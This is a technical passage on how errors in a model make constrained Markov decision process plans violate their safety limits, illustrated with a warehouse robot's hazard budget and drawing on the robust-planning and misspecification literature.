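| True p | Hazards per trip (limit 0.05) | Best reward within the limit | Best reward minus 8 | (δ, ε)-regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
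| 0.06 | 0.03 | 9.33 | 1.33 | (0, 1.33) |
| 0.08 | 0.04 | 8.50 | 0.50 | (0, 0.50) |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 8.00 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 0.12 | 0.06 | 7.67 | −0.33 | (0.01, 0) |
| 0.14 | 0.07 | 7.43 | −0.57 | (0.02, 0) |

If the true p is 0.06, the policy stays well within the limit but earns 1.33 less than the 9.33 the robot could earn by taking the shortcut on 83 per cent of trips. If the true p is 0.14, the policy causes 0.07 hazards per trip, 40 per cent over the limit. The best policy that meets the limit then takes the shortcut on only 36 per cent of trips and earns 7.43.

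The infeasible plan looks 0.57 better than optimal when judged by the usual measure, its loss relative to the optimum. An operator who monitors only the reward will see 8, exactly as the model predicted, and have no reason to suspect that the plan exceeds its limit.

The (δ, ε) pair of Tercan and Ozay corrects for this. At p = 0.14, raising the limit from 0.05 to 0.07 raises the best reward from 7.43 to 8, so the apparent gain of 0.57 comes entirely from allowing 0.02 extra hazards. However, the pair does not always rank two policies. Scores of (0, 1.33) and (0.02, 0) are each better in one respect, so choosing between them requires deciding how much reward a hazard is worth, which the limit was supposed to make unnecessary.

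In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective*, Aggarwal, Mondal and Bai (2024) also track two quantities for an agent that estimates its model while acting: the reward it has missed compared with the best feasible policy, and its accumulated cost above the limit. Both can grow early on, when the estimates are poor.

### Optimisation uses up the slack

An arbitrary policy would often still meet the limit if p were modestly wrong. One that takes the shortcut on a fifth of trips causes 0.02 hazards per trip in the model and stays within the limit until p exceeds 0.25. The planner rejects this policy because it earns only 6.8. As long as accepting more hazards increases reward, the optimal plan uses the whole allowance. The constraint then binds, and any p above 0.10 violates it.

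This mechanism stops when using more of the allowance would earn no more reward. With a limit of 0.12, the robot would always take the shortcut, cause 0.10 hazards per trip in the model and remain feasible for any p up to 0.12. The unused allowance gives the plan a margin for model error that the planner did not have to add. Zadorojniy and Shwartz (2005), in *Robustness of policies in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, note that a plan remains optimal if one deletes the constraints that do not bind.

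A planner restricted to deterministic policies can also end up with slack. At the fork with the original limit, it must choose the detour, which stays feasible whatever the error in p. This protection reduces reward substantially, by 2, and is partly luck, because the same planner would always take the shortcut if p̂ were 0.05 or less.

In general, a plan is safe from parameter error if its slack in the model is at least as large as the possible shift in its cost. One can check this only after planning. *Combating Conservativeness in Data-Driven Optimization under Uncertainty* (Lam and Qian, 2019) points out that the problem may not arise for a solution in the interior of the feasible region, but that nobody knows in advance where the solution will lie.

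### Why the limit fails about half the time

Suppose the true p is 0.10 and a modeller estimates it as p̂ from test trips past the loading bay. The planner then takes the shortcut with probability 0.05/p̂, or always if p̂ is 0.05 or less. In execution, the robot averages 0.10 × 0.05/p̂ hazards per trip, or 0.10 if it always takes the shortcut. The average exceeds the limit of 0.05 exactly when p̂ is below 0.10. If the estimate is equally likely to be too low or too high, the plan breaks the limit in about half of cases.

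With 100 test trips, the estimate is too low with probability 0.45, exactly right with probability 0.13 and too high with probability 0.42. With 10,000 test trips, it is too low with probability 0.495. More data therefore make violations smaller but not rarer. With 100 trips, an estimate one standard deviation too low is 0.07, which leads to 0.071 hazards per trip. With 10,000 trips, it is 0.097, which leads to 0.0515 hazards per trip. Lam and Qian make this argument generally for optimisation problems in which a sample average replaces an unknown expectation in a constraint. They conclude that any reasonable confidence in feasibility requires some margin on top of the estimate.

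The errors also do not cancel across a fleet of robots. Suppose half the robots have p̂ = 0.08 and half have p̂ = 0.12. The first group takes the shortcut on 62.5 per cent of trips and causes 0.0625 hazards per trip, while the second takes it on 41.7 per cent and causes 0.0417. The average is 0.0521 hazards per trip, which is above the limit even though the average estimate is correct.

The figure of one half depends on a binding constraint and a roughly symmetric error, and it can be badly wrong without them:

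- For rare hazards it is far too low. If the true p is 0.001, the limit is 0.0005 and the modeller runs 100 test trips, there is a 90 per cent chance of seeing no hazard at all. The planner then always takes the shortcut and causes twice the permitted number of hazards.
- With several binding constraints it is also too low. If three constraints each hold with probability one half, independently of one another, all three hold in only one case in eight.
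- A systematic bias can push it either way. If the test trips all took place in quiet weeks, nearly every plan will break the limit, and if the modeller deliberately rounds p̂ up, few will.

This probability is also taken over data sets, so it describes how often this way of planning produces a plan that exceeds the limit. For an operator with one robot and one model, the plan either meets the limit or does not.

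### Choosing among many policies makes it worse

When the planner has several risky routes to choose from instead of one, it tends to choose one whose risk the model understates. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for estimates of value. Even if every estimate is right on average, the option with the highest estimate is disproportionately likely to be overestimated, so its true value will on average fall short of the estimate.

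Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022), in *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?*, calculate the shortfall for options of equal true value whose estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. With a single option the shortfall is zero, because no selection takes place. It is 56 per cent of an estimate's standard deviation with two options and 174 per cent with fifteen.

When the plan must meet a limit, this disappointment becomes a violation. Suppose the warehouse has several shortcuts, each earning 10 with a true hazard probability of 0.10, and the modeller tests each of them 100 times. The planner picks the one with the lowest p̂, because the model allows it to use that one most often. The plan therefore exceeds the limit if any estimate is below 0.10. The probability of this is 0.45 with one shortcut, 0.70 with two, 0.95 with five and nearly 1 with twenty. With twenty, there is also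 a 69 per cent chance that at least one estimate is 0.05 or less, in which case the planner sends the robot down that shortcut on every trip, at twice the permitted hazard rate.

The effect applies to estimates of risk as well as averages. Kettunen and Salo (2017) show that random errors in value estimates greatly affect the estimated risk of a chosen portfolio of projects. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned models used for planning, lists this effect among the reasons why predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety.

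Vilkkumaa and Liesiö estimated the strength of the curse in real decisions, using 5,610 choices among alternatives for transport infrastructure projects, with total cost overruns of $2.77 billion. They attribute only about 24 per cent of the overruns to estimates that were systematically too low, and the rest to selection. This split is an estimate, because nobody observes the true cost of a project that was never built, and they had to infer those costs with a statistical model. Still, it suggests that a model can be correct on average over all options and still be seriously misleading about the chosen one.

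The optimizer's curse weakens when one option is clearly better than the others, because small errors then rarely change the choice, but it weakens slowly as the gap grows. In Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper, the expected disappointment with three options is 0.85 standard deviations when the true values are equal, 0.54 (originally 0.22) when they are one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 when they are three standard deviations apart.

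Errors that all options share have no such effect either. If a faulty sensor understates the hazard on every shortcut by the same amount, the chosen shortcut may exceed the limit, but choosing among them doesn't make the excess any larger. Policies in an MDP share part of their error. With 20 states and two actions in each, there are about a million deterministic policies, but all of them are evaluated with the same 40 estimated next-state distributions, so their errors are far from independent.

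Testing the chosen plan on fresh data removes the selection effect from its estimated cost, provided the planner does not then use the results to choose another plan. Lam and Qian split their data for this reason, using one part to compute a plan for each of several levels of caution and the other to select the best plan that passes. Some selection remains, but only among these few plans rather than all possible ones.

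A Bayesian estimate can remove the curse, but the one-half argument still applies. Suppose p̂ is the average of p given all the data, calculated from a correct prior. Choosing a route using the same data then adds no further bias. At the fork, the expected number of hazards given the data is (0.05/p̂) × p̂ = 0.05. But p is still about as likely to be above p̂ as below it, so the plan breaks the limit about half the time.

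### How far the optimum moves

If a small error in the model changed the best plan only slightly, one might hope to correct the plan as estimates improve. Altman and Shwartz (1991) examine this for finite CMDPs in *Sensitivity of constrained Markov decision processes*. They replace the transition probabilities, costs and discount factor with sequences that converge to the true ones, and use the linear program to establish when the optimal value also converges. Their results bear on adaptive controllers, which update their models as they run.

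Even when the optimal value converges, every plan along the way can exceed the limit. For example, if successive estimates of p are 0.09, 0.099 and 0.0999, the planned reward approaches 8, but each plan still exceeds the limit, though by less than the one before.

The optimal value can also jump when the model changes slightly. Altman and Gaitsgory (1993) give conditions under which the optimal value and policy are stable, and study "singular" problems in which they are not. If the limit is zero in the fork example, the robot can always take the shortcut and earn 10 when p = 0, but must always take the detour and earn 6 when p is one in a million. The value jumps because no policy stays strictly below the limit (ζ = 0). With a limit of 0.05, the best reward changes smoothly with p.

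Optimal policies are less stable than optimal values. Zadorojniy and Shwartz prove that a policy's cost changes continuously with its action probabilities, but stress that the optimal policy need not change continuously with the problem's parameters. Suppose the warehouse has a second shortcut that earns 14 with a hazard probability of 0.20. Both shortcuts then earn 40 more than the detour per expected hazard, and taking either the first on half of trips or the second on a quarter of them earns 8. If the modeller lowers the second shortcut's hazard probability to 0.199, the optimal policy stops using the first shortcut entirely, while the optimal reward rises by only 0.01.

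Their positive result covers changes in the limits. Changing an optimal policy's action probabilities only in states where it already randomises gives a policy that is optimal for the limits it then meets exactly, as long as it stays within any limits that did not bind before. At the fork, this also covers errors in p, because 0.14x ≤ 0.05 is the same condition as 0.10x ≤ 0.036. The robot can correct for the error by changing only its probabilities there. In larger problems, a wrong transition probability changes the equations of the linear program, not just the limits on their right-hand side, so the result no longer applies.

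### A wrong starting distribution

A model with correct transition probabilities can still give an infeasible plan if it is wrong about where trips start. A planner that assumes half of all trips start beyond the fork, where there are no hazards, sends every robot that reaches the fork down the shortcut. If every trip actually starts at the fork, the robots cause 0.10 hazards per trip, twice the limit.

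An expected-cost constraint limits the average cost over start states, so a plan can exceed the limit from risky starts if safe starts keep the average within it. If safe starts are less common in execution than in the model, the average cost rises and can exceed the limit. In an unconstrained MDP, a wrong start distribution does not make the plan suboptimal, because one policy is optimal for every start state, as *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) recalls.

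When a constraint limits only an expected value, runs below the limit can offset runs above it. This can violate *Bellman's principle*, which says that the rest of an optimal plan is optimal from any state the plan reaches. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that a CMDP with limits on expected frequencies can have a unique optimal policy that violates this principle. Constraints that each run must satisfy on its own avoid this problem, because one run can't offset another.

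Tercan and Ozay bound how much reward the nominal plan could lose under a new starting distribution without solving the CMDP again. They use the *dual* of the linear program, which puts a price λ on each unit of cost and assigns each starting state s a value W(s) after payment of that price. The starting distribution appears only in the objective of the dual problem, so prices and values computed for one distribution still give a valid upper bound for any other. With an upper limit d on cost, the best reward from a new starting distribution β₁ satisfies

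V*(β₁) ≤ Σ_s β₁(s) W(s) + λd.

At the fork λ is 40, and W is 6 for either route, since 10 − 40 × 0.10 = 6. If trips that start beyond the fork also earn 6, the bound is 6 + 40 × 0.05 = 8 for every starting distribution. When half of all trips start beyond the fork, the half-and-half policy earns 7 and causes 0.025 hazards per trip, so its regret is at most (0, 1). This bound is exact because the best policy earns 8. When three quarters start beyond the fork, the half-and-half policy earns 6.5 and the best policy earns 7, so the bound of 1.5 on the loss is three times too large. The hazard limit no longer binds, so λ = 40 is too high.

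In 100 randomly generated CMDPs, the median gap between this bound and the true optimum was at most about 0.3 per cent, even for starting distributions far from the nominal one. Tercan and Ozay also tested it on a pendulum that a motor must hold upright above a water surface, with limits on time under water and energy use. They computed one policy for starts near the top, one for starts at the bottom and one for starts spread evenly, and tried each on 100 random starting distributions. The policy for starts near the top was feasible and within 0.01 of the optimum on 33 of these distributions, the policy for starts at the bottom on 1, and the policy for evenly spread starts on 51.

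The first and second policies did badly for opposite reasons. The pendulum needs little energy when it starts near the top, so the first policy could use very large torques in other states with little effect on its average energy use. Those torques broke the energy limit from most other starts. The policies for bottom and even starts met the limit from more starting positions, but they tended to be too cautious and lost some reward. An operator who cannot predict where runs will begin might reasonably prefer excess caution. Tercan and Ozay analyze only the starting distribution and leave errors in the transition probabilities to future work.

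### Violations that a correct model permits

A single hazard at the loading bay does not show that the model is wrong. The half-and-half policy meets a hazard on 5 per cent of trips when p is 0.10, which the operator's limit allows, and on 7 per cent when p is 0.14. In the second case, five of every seven hazards are within the allowance and two result from model error, but nothing about an individual hazard shows which kind it is.

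The difference appears only in the hazard rate over many trips. If the model is correct, we expect five hazards in 100 trips, but seven or more will occur about 23 per cent of the time. In 10,000 trips, we expect 500 with a standard deviation of about 22, so the 700 that would occur at p = 0.14 could hardly be chance. A test that raises a false alarm 5 per cent of the time and detects this error 80 per cent of the time needs about 800 trips. Over those trips, the robot will have had around 56 hazards instead of the 40 the model predicts.

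A total can also hide periods when the policy exceeded the limit. Aggarwal and colleagues sum the cost minus the limit over the whole run and count only a positive total as a violation. A robot that averages 0.07 hazards per trip for its first thousand trips and 0.03 for the next thousand ends with a violation of about zero, although its policy was infeasible for half of those trips. This measure suits a resource such as fuel, where later savings make up for earlier excess, better than it suits collisions.

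Chance constraints involve two probabilities. The first is the probability of a hazard in a run, which the operator accepts up to a set limit. The second is the probability that the plan breaks this limit because the data gave a misleading estimate. Lam and Qian require the second to be small as well, for example at most 5 per cent. If a planner puts p̂ straight into a binding constraint, the plan meets the limit in the model, but the probability that its true probability of a hazard exceeds the limit is about one half.

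An almost-sure constraint requires a bad event to have probability zero. If the planner has correctly proved that the plan meets this requirement in the model, a single occurrence of the event during execution shows that the model is wrong.

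## What happens when the model leaves something out?

When a robot has an accident that its model left out, better estimates of the model's probabilities would not have helped. Estimation only adjusts the numbers already in the model, so a structural error like this one can remain no matter how much data the robot collects, while parameter errors usually shrink with more data.

### A missing outcome

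Suppose the robot has a 0.001 probability of breaking down permanently at each step, and the model leaves breakdowns out. The transition error ε_T is then 0.002. Under the model, the probability of a breakdown is zero however long the run, but the true probability over t steps is 1 − 0.999^t. This is 1 per cent for ten steps, 9.5 per cent for a hundred, 63 per cent for a thousand and 100 per cent over an unlimited horizon.

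The earlier bounds still apply to a fixed horizon or a discounted total, since ε_T includes the probability of outcomes the model leaves out. With discounting, however, the robot can satisfy a limit on breakdowns even though it is certain to break down eventually. At γ = 0.99, its expected discounted number of breakdowns is about 0.09, which is within a discounted limit of 0.10.

Guarantees that something will never happen are more fragile. The probability of a path through the states is the product of its transition probabilities, so it is positive whenever all of them are. To check an almost-sure constraint in a finite model, we can draw an arrow for every transition with positive probability under the plan and see whether any chain of arrows leads from the start to the bad event. The sizes of the probabilities do not matter, so a ban on hazards at the fork leaves only the detour for any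 p above zero. If a forklift also crosses the detour, even once in a million trips, no feasible plan exists. Runtime filters that block actions leading towards a bad state often rely on the same arrows.

A planner that is unsure whether a bad outcome is possible can include it in the model. When the aim is to avoid something, this is cautious but sacrifices some reward. When the aim is to reach something, an extra transition can make the planner overestimate its chance of success. Chatterjee (2011), in *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games*, gives an example with two states. One system never leaves the first state, while the other moves from it to the second state with probability ε at each step. The probability of eventually reaching the second state is 0 in the one system and 1 in the other, for any ε > 0.

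Chatterjee calls two systems *structurally equivalent* if they have the same states, actions and possible transitions, and differ only in the probabilities. His theorems are about two-player games, including MDPs, where only one player has choices. The players have long-run goals such as "return to the charger again and again without ever meeting a hazard". The value of a state is the highest probability with which the controller can achieve the goal from there. Chatterjee cites an earlier result that the states with value 1 are the same in all structurally equivalent systems.

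For the other states, Chatterjee bounds the change in value. If every transition probability is right to within a factor of 1 + r and there are n states, the value changes by at most

(1 + r)^(2n) − 1.

The value of a fixed policy can be written as a ratio of two polynomials in the transition probabilities, each with non-negative coefficients and degree at most n. Changing every probability by a factor of at most 1 + r changes each polynomial by a factor of at most (1 + r)^n, so the ratio changes by a factor of at most (1 + r)^(2n). The proof starts with discounted rewards and then lets the discount factors approach 1. The bound still holds in the limit because it does not contain the discount factors, whereas the simulation lemma's bound goes to infinity as γ approaches 1. With ten states and probabilities accurate to within 1 per cent, the value changes by at most 0.22, and with 0.1 per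 cent by at most 0.02.

A deterministic policy that is optimal in the model is also close to optimal in any structurally equivalent MDP with similar enough probabilities. With ten states and a smallest positive probability of 0.1, the policy loses at most 0.1 if the probabilities differ by no more than about 0.0001. The model must therefore be very accurate for this guarantee to apply, and small errors can matter more when there are more states. In a random walk that starts in the middle of a line of 101 states, an error of 0.001 in the probability of stepping left changes the probability of ending at the left end from 0.50 to about 0.55. If the model gives probability zero to a transition that can happen, the factor 1 + r is infinite and there is no bound on the loss.

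Chatterjee defends the assumption of structural equivalence by arguing that designers typically know which variables can change in a given state and have to estimate only the probabilities. This argument is more convincing for a communication protocol than for a loading bay, and test data cannot settle whether the assumption holds. A robot that breaks down with probability 0.001 per step has a 37 per cent chance of completing a thousand test steps without a breakdown, which would give an observed frequency of zero. A tester needs about 3,000 steps for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one breakdown.

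### A missing variable

Now suppose the floor of the loading bay is icy on 20 per cent of days. On icy days, each trip through the bay meets a hazard with probability 0.5, and on other days it meets none. The average probability per trip is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, as in the nominal model, but the model has no variable for ice and treats hazards on different trips as independent. The robot takes the shortcut five times a day, and the operator allows two or more hazards on at most 10 per cent of days.

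| Hazards in five shortcut trips on one day | Model | True system |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probability of at least one | 41.0% | 19.4% |
| Probability of two or more | 8.1% | 16.3% |
| Probability of four or more | 0.05% | 3.8% |

The plan meets the chance constraint in the model but breaks it in the true system, even though the model's average is correct. Hazards in the true system cluster on a few bad days, so the model overstates the probability of at least one hazard and understates the probability of four or more by a factor of about 80. The omission can therefore make the model too pessimistic or too optimistic, depending on the event.

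A limit on the expected number of hazards is less sensitive to the omission, but only if the robot's choice of route is unrelated to the ice. Suppose the robot takes the shortcut when the detour is congested, and the detour is congested on every trip on icy days and on 37.5 per cent of trips on dry days. The robot still takes the shortcut on half of all trips, so the model predicts 0.05 hazards per trip. The true number is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, twice the limit, because the robot uses the shortcut most when it is dangerous.

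The omission also lowers the reward. Under the original limit of 0.05 hazards per trip, a robot whose state included whether there was ice could take the shortcut on every trip on dry days and on half of its trips on icy days. It would earn 9.6 on average instead of 8. Improving the estimate of p cannot recover the difference, because the best policy depends on whether there is ice.

An omitted variable looks like chance to the planner. Talvitie notes that people often perceive Atari games as random although the games are fully deterministic. Real chance would leave the trips independent, but ice makes their hazards correlated. After one hazard, the floor is certainly icy, so the next trip meets a hazard with probability 0.5. A modeller could notice this by comparing daily hazard totals with the model's predictions, because the totals have a variance of 1.25 instead of the predicted 0.45.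 Correlated sensor errors cause a similar problem when the robot has to infer a hidden state.

Models trained to predict reward are especially likely to drop such a variable. At the fork, ice has no effect on reward, so a model can predict reward perfectly without it. Wang and colleagues make the general point that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in a variable the agent needs to choose safely. They apply this to systems such as MuZero, a planning program that learns to predict rewards, values and good moves without reconstructing what it observes.

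An overall measure of prediction error may not reveal the problem either. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) describes an experiment that adds noise to one variable a planner needs to tell which goal is active. Of 240 episodes, 197 succeeded, 35 ended in a hazard and 8 ran out of time, but total prediction error did not distinguish these outcomes. The experiment corrupts a variable instead of deleting it, but the planner loses the same kind of information.

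### A cost that does not measure the harm

Even if a model predicts every transition correctly, its plan can cause more harm than the operator intended to allow if the cost function leaves some of that harm out. Suppose the operator wants to limit all near-collisions, but the cost function counts only those with forklifts. A third route, along a pedestrian walkway, earns 9, has no forklifts and causes 0.20 near-collisions with people per trip. The planner splits the trips evenly between the shortcut and the walkway, which earns an average of 9.5 and keeps counted near-collisions exactly at the limit of 0.05 per trip. The true average is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15 near-collisions per trip, three times what the operator meant to allow.

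The same cost function did no harm when the robot had only the shortcut and the detour, because neither route put people at risk. The omission matters once a route offers high reward at low recorded cost, and an optimiser will find such routes. If the cost counted both kinds of near-collision, the planner would not use the walkway and would return to the half-and-half policy, which earns 8.

Monitoring doesn't reveal this error if it uses the same cost function. The operator sees 0.05 forklift near-collisions per trip, as predicted. The feasibility certificate is valid in the true system, but it bounds the recorded cost, not the harm. To bound the harm, we need to know how much the recorded cost can understate it. If the gap is at most κ per step, a plan whose expected discounted cost is at most d causes at most d + κ/(1 − γ) of expected discounted harm. With γ = 0.9, a gap of 0.01 per step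 adds 0.1 to the bound.

Errors in the cost and dynamics can also combine, as errors in reward and dynamics did in Talvitie's game. A collision detector that works on every real camera image may miss a collision in a predicted image where the robot and forklift have blurred into one shape, and the planner would then assign no cost to the crash.

### What more data does

With more data, a parameter estimate converges to the truth if the truth is among the candidates. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Supervised Learning* (2022) compares two modeling mistakes in linear regression, a prediction problem without actions. The error from a wrong initial guess about the average size of the coefficients decays to zero as data accumulate, but if the model lacks one of the input features, some error remains however much data the learner sees.

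Esponda and Pouzo (2021), in *Equilibrium in misspecified Markov decision processes*, study what happens when the learner also acts. Their agent considers a family of transition functions T_θ, none of which is the true T, and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule as it goes. The measure of fit is a weighted *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

K(m, θ) = Σ_{s,a} m(s, a) Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) ln [T(s, a, s′) / T_θ(s, a, s′)].

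The inner sum is zero if T_θ is right about action a in state s, and positive otherwise. The weight m(s, a) is how often, in the long run, the agent takes that action in that state. If these frequencies settle down, the agent's beliefs concentrate on the models with the smallest K. Esponda and Pouzo call the result a *Berk–Nash equilibrium* if the agent's actions are optimal given these beliefs and if, under those actions, the true system keeps producing the frequencies m. They prove that an equilibrium exists when states and actions are finite and the family meets some regularity conditions. *On Existence of Berk-Nash Equilibria in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (Anderson, Duanmu and colleagues, 2022) covers infinite spaces, which many economic applications need. The agent's behaviour might never settle, but if it does, then under further conditions it settles on an equilibrium.

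The two kinds of omission affect the formula differently. If a model gives probability zero to something that happens, the logarithm is infinite, and a single occurrence rules the model out. Esponda and Pouzo therefore assume that the family contains models that allow every real outcome. A missing variable produces no such contradiction. Among models with independent hazards, p = 0.10 fits the icy loading bay best, so the robot becomes ever more certain of 0.10 and keeps predicting two or more hazards on 8.1 per cent of days. The weights also matter, because a robot that never takes the shortcut gets no data about it and can remain wrong for ever.

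The model that fits the data best may not be the best one for planning. Suppose the planner chooses how many of the day's five trips use the shortcut, again allowing two or more hazards on at most 10 per cent of days. In the true system, at most three trips can use the shortcut within that limit. With the best-fitting model, p = 0.10, the planner chooses five and breaks the limit. With any p between 0.15 and 0.19, it chooses three, the right number, although these models fit the data worse and overstate the average hazard rate by at least half.

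When the data depend on the agent's own choices, an error in the model can lead to choices that make the error worse. Esponda and Pouzo's 2015 working paper gives the example of a worker who must estimate how often job offers arrive. Employers fire more people when offers are scarce, but she believes the two are unrelated. Suppose offers arrive in 40 per cent of periods overall, but in only 30 per cent of the periods in which she loses her job. She learns about offers only while unemployed, so her data mix periods after she has turned down a job, when the rate is the correct 40 per cent, with periods in which she has just lost one, when it is 30 per cent. Her estimate settles in between, so she underestimates her prospects and accepts wages she should refuse. She then turns down fewer jobs and collects less of the unbiased data, which lowers her estimate further.

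The direction of such errors is hard to predict. In the same paper, a seller who does not realise that a sale today makes a sale tomorrow more likely may set prices too high, as one would expect, but for some demand functions sets them too low.

A poorly fitting model can also be harmless. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (2023) identifies highly misspecified MDPs, and simpler problems with a single repeated choice, in which standard learning algorithms still find the optimal policy, because choosing the best action only requires ranking the actions correctly. But a constraint sets a fixed limit on cost, so even with a correct ranking, a plan can violate that limit if the model's costs are wrong.

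### What the planner has to assume

Calculations within a model cannot bound the effect of something the model omits, and past data cannot do so without further assumptions. Suppose a robot has completed N steps without a breakdown. If its chance of breaking down were 1/N per step, it would have had about a 37 per cent chance of completing those steps, but it would almost certainly break down within the next 10N. The robot would also be certain to have the same record if it were safe until next January, when a new door opens onto the shortcut.

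Even knowing that the model has only one error may not help, as in the search through 1,000 aisles. Jiang proves in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model* that, in the worst case, the number of real runs needed grows with the number of states, as it would without a model.

Jiang removes this difficulty by assuming that the best value in the model is at least as high as the true optimum, and stays so whichever of the model's errors are corrected. If a plan then earns much less than predicted, it must have passed through a part of the model that is wrong, and the agent can correct that part and plan again. The number of real runs needed depends on the number of errors and the length of a run, but not on the number of states. This guarantee is about reward. If the errors concern hazards, the robot may have an accident during the runs that expose them.

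For a constraint, the most direct assumption is an upper limit u on the probability of an unmodelled outcome at each step. The probability of meeting one within H steps is then at most uH. To keep this bound to 0.05 over 1,000 steps, u must be at most 0.00005, and a tester would need about 60,000 steps without such an outcome to support that limit with 95 per cent confidence. The calculation also assumes that every test step carries the same risk as a step in execution. If the tests all took place in summer, 60,000 steps without a hazard would provide no evidence about the risk from ice.

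## How does a wrong model distort beliefs about a hidden state?

A robot that cannot see whether a loading bay is safe has to infer this from sensor readings. It uses the same model to make this inference and to predict the results of its actions, so an error in the model can distort both. Even if the robot correctly predicts what every action would do in each state, it may still exceed a limit because it is wrong about which state it is in.

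### One belief update

The belief update

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) Σ_s T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

has three inputs that can be wrong. It starts from the old belief b, which at the first step is the *prior*, the probabilities that the designer assigned to the states before any observation. The transition model T turns b into a prediction of the state after the action. The observation model O then multiplies each state's predicted probability by the probability of observing o there. The denominator is the sum of these products, which is also the model's forecast of how likely the observation was.

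The planner then uses the same T and O to compare actions. For each action, it computes the expected reward and cost under b′ and predicts which observations could follow and how they would change the belief. If the modelled sensor is more accurate than the real one, the planner also overestimates the value of another reading.

With only two possible states, the update is simplest in odds. If a hazard is either present or absent for the whole time the robot waits, then after n reports

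odds of a hazard = prior odds × r₁ × r₂ × … × r_n,

where each r is the probability of that report with a hazard divided by its probability without one. A wrong prior multiplies the odds by one fixed factor, however many reports follow. A wrong observation model multiplies them by a further factor at every report. A wrong transition model does its damage between reports, when the hazard may come or go.

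### Two clear reports

Suppose the prior probability of a hazard in the loading bay is 0.5. A sensor reports "clear" with probability 0.90 when there is no hazard. When there is one, it reports "clear" with probability 0.05 in the model but 0.20 in reality. The operator lets the robot enter only if the probability of a hazard is at most 1 per cent.

| Reports so far | How often they occur | Modelled risk | Correct risk |
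|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 55% | 5.3% | 18.2% |
| Clear, clear | 42.5% | 0.31% | 4.7% |
| One clear, one alarm | 25% | 34.5% | 64.0% |
| Alarm, alarm | 32.5% | 98.9% | 98.5% |

After one clear report, the robot waits because the modelled risk is still above the limit. After two, it enters, although the true risk is almost five times the limit. Each clear report should multiply the odds of danger by 0.20/0.90, but the robot multiplies them by 0.05/0.90, so it understates them by a factor of 4 after one report and 16 after two. With the correct model, it would need four clear reports, because three leave a risk of 1.09 per cent, still above the limit.

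The planner stops looking as soon as the modelled risk falls below the limit, while the correct risk is still above it. If the robot kept looking, further clear reports would bring both risks close to zero.

The error is hard to detect from the reports alone. The model predicts two clear reports on 40.6 per cent of occasions, and they occur on 42.5 per cent. A test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference would need over 4,000 occasions. A few dozen trials with a known hazard in the bay would be enough to show that the model's 0.05 is wrong.

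### Reports that repeat each other

Suppose the 0.05 is right, but the second report just repeats the first, perhaps because the camera has frozen. The second "clear" is certain whether or not there is a hazard, so its ratio is 1 and the correct risk stays at 5.3 per cent. The robot treats the reports as independent and again arrives at 0.31 per cent. After ten identical reports, its modelled risk is below one in a trillion, while the correct risk is still 5.3 per cent.

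This is a structural error because the model has no variable for the state of the camera. Checking the sensor one report at a time would not reveal the error, since each report is exactly as accurate as the model assumes. Even if the camera freezes only occasionally, the correct risk after two clear reports can exceed 1 per cent. This happens if the second report is a copy of the first just over 12 per cent of the time and independent otherwise.

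A transition error can have a similar effect. Suppose the sensor model is right and the reports are independent, but a forklift arrives with probability 0.02 in each step while the model assumes that nothing changes. After two clear reports the correct risk is 0.43 per cent, close to the modelled 0.31. When the robot enters one step later, the correct risk has risen to 2.4 per cent. More clear reports cannot bring the risk on entry below 2 per cent, because a forklift can still arrive after the last report.

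### Observations that the model rules out

Zeros in the model do more lasting damage than small errors. If the model assigns probability 0 to a "clear" report when a hazard is present, one such report reduces the modelled risk to zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability by a ratio, so no later report can raise it. The robot would dismiss ten alarms in a row as false, although a hazard would by then be almost certain. The belief can recover only if the transition model allows a new hazard to arrive.

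Bayes' rule is undefined when an observation has probability zero in every state the belief allows, because its denominator is then zero. *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control* (Demirci, Kara and Yüksel, 2025) gives an example in which this happens half the time with an almost perfect transition model. A position lies between 0 and 1, and a sensor reports whether it is at least 1/2. In the true system, the next position is 0 or exactly 1/2, with equal probability. In the nth model, it is 0 or 1/2 − 1/n, also with equal probability. Under the model, the sensor always reports "below", so a report of "at least 1/2" has probability zero. When the sensor reports "below", the true position is 0, but the belief computed from the model is still split equally between 0 and 1/2 − 1/n. Both failures persist for every n, although the predicted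 position is at most 1/n from the true one.

A program needs a rule for what to believe after an observation that its model rules out, such as keeping the old prediction or starting again from the prior. Demirci and colleagues assume that the controller has a fixed belief ready for every observation, including these. This assumption keeps the mathematics well defined, but it does not guarantee that the substitute belief is a good one.

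### When a wrong prior matters

A nearly correct prior can also change what an observation means. *Robustness to Incorrect Priors in Partially Observed Stochastic Control* (Kara and Yüksel, 2018) gives an example in which a controller makes a single guess at a hidden number and is penalized by the squared error. Half the time the sensor returns the exact number, and otherwise it returns 0, as when a network drops a message. The hidden number is 0 or 1 with equal probability, but the nth prior replaces the 0 with 1/n.

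Under the wrong prior, a reading of 0 can only be a dropped message. It therefore says nothing about the number, and the best guess is close to 1/2. In reality the sensor also returns 0 whenever the number is 0, which makes 0 twice as likely as 1 after such a reading, and the best guess is 1/3. As n grows, the average cost of the controller's guesses tends to 3/16, while the optimum is 1/6. The controller itself expects a cost near 1/8. (The paper labels 3/16 as the limit of the optimal cost under the wrong prior. That limit is in fact 1/8, and 3/16 is the limit of what the resulting policy costs under the true prior. The optimal cost jumps either way.)

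The two priors converge weakly, but the L1 distance between them is 1 for every n. Kara and Yüksel prove that, under mild conditions, the optimal cost converges if this distance goes to zero. Under further assumptions about the sensor, weak convergence of the priors is enough for the optimal cost to converge.

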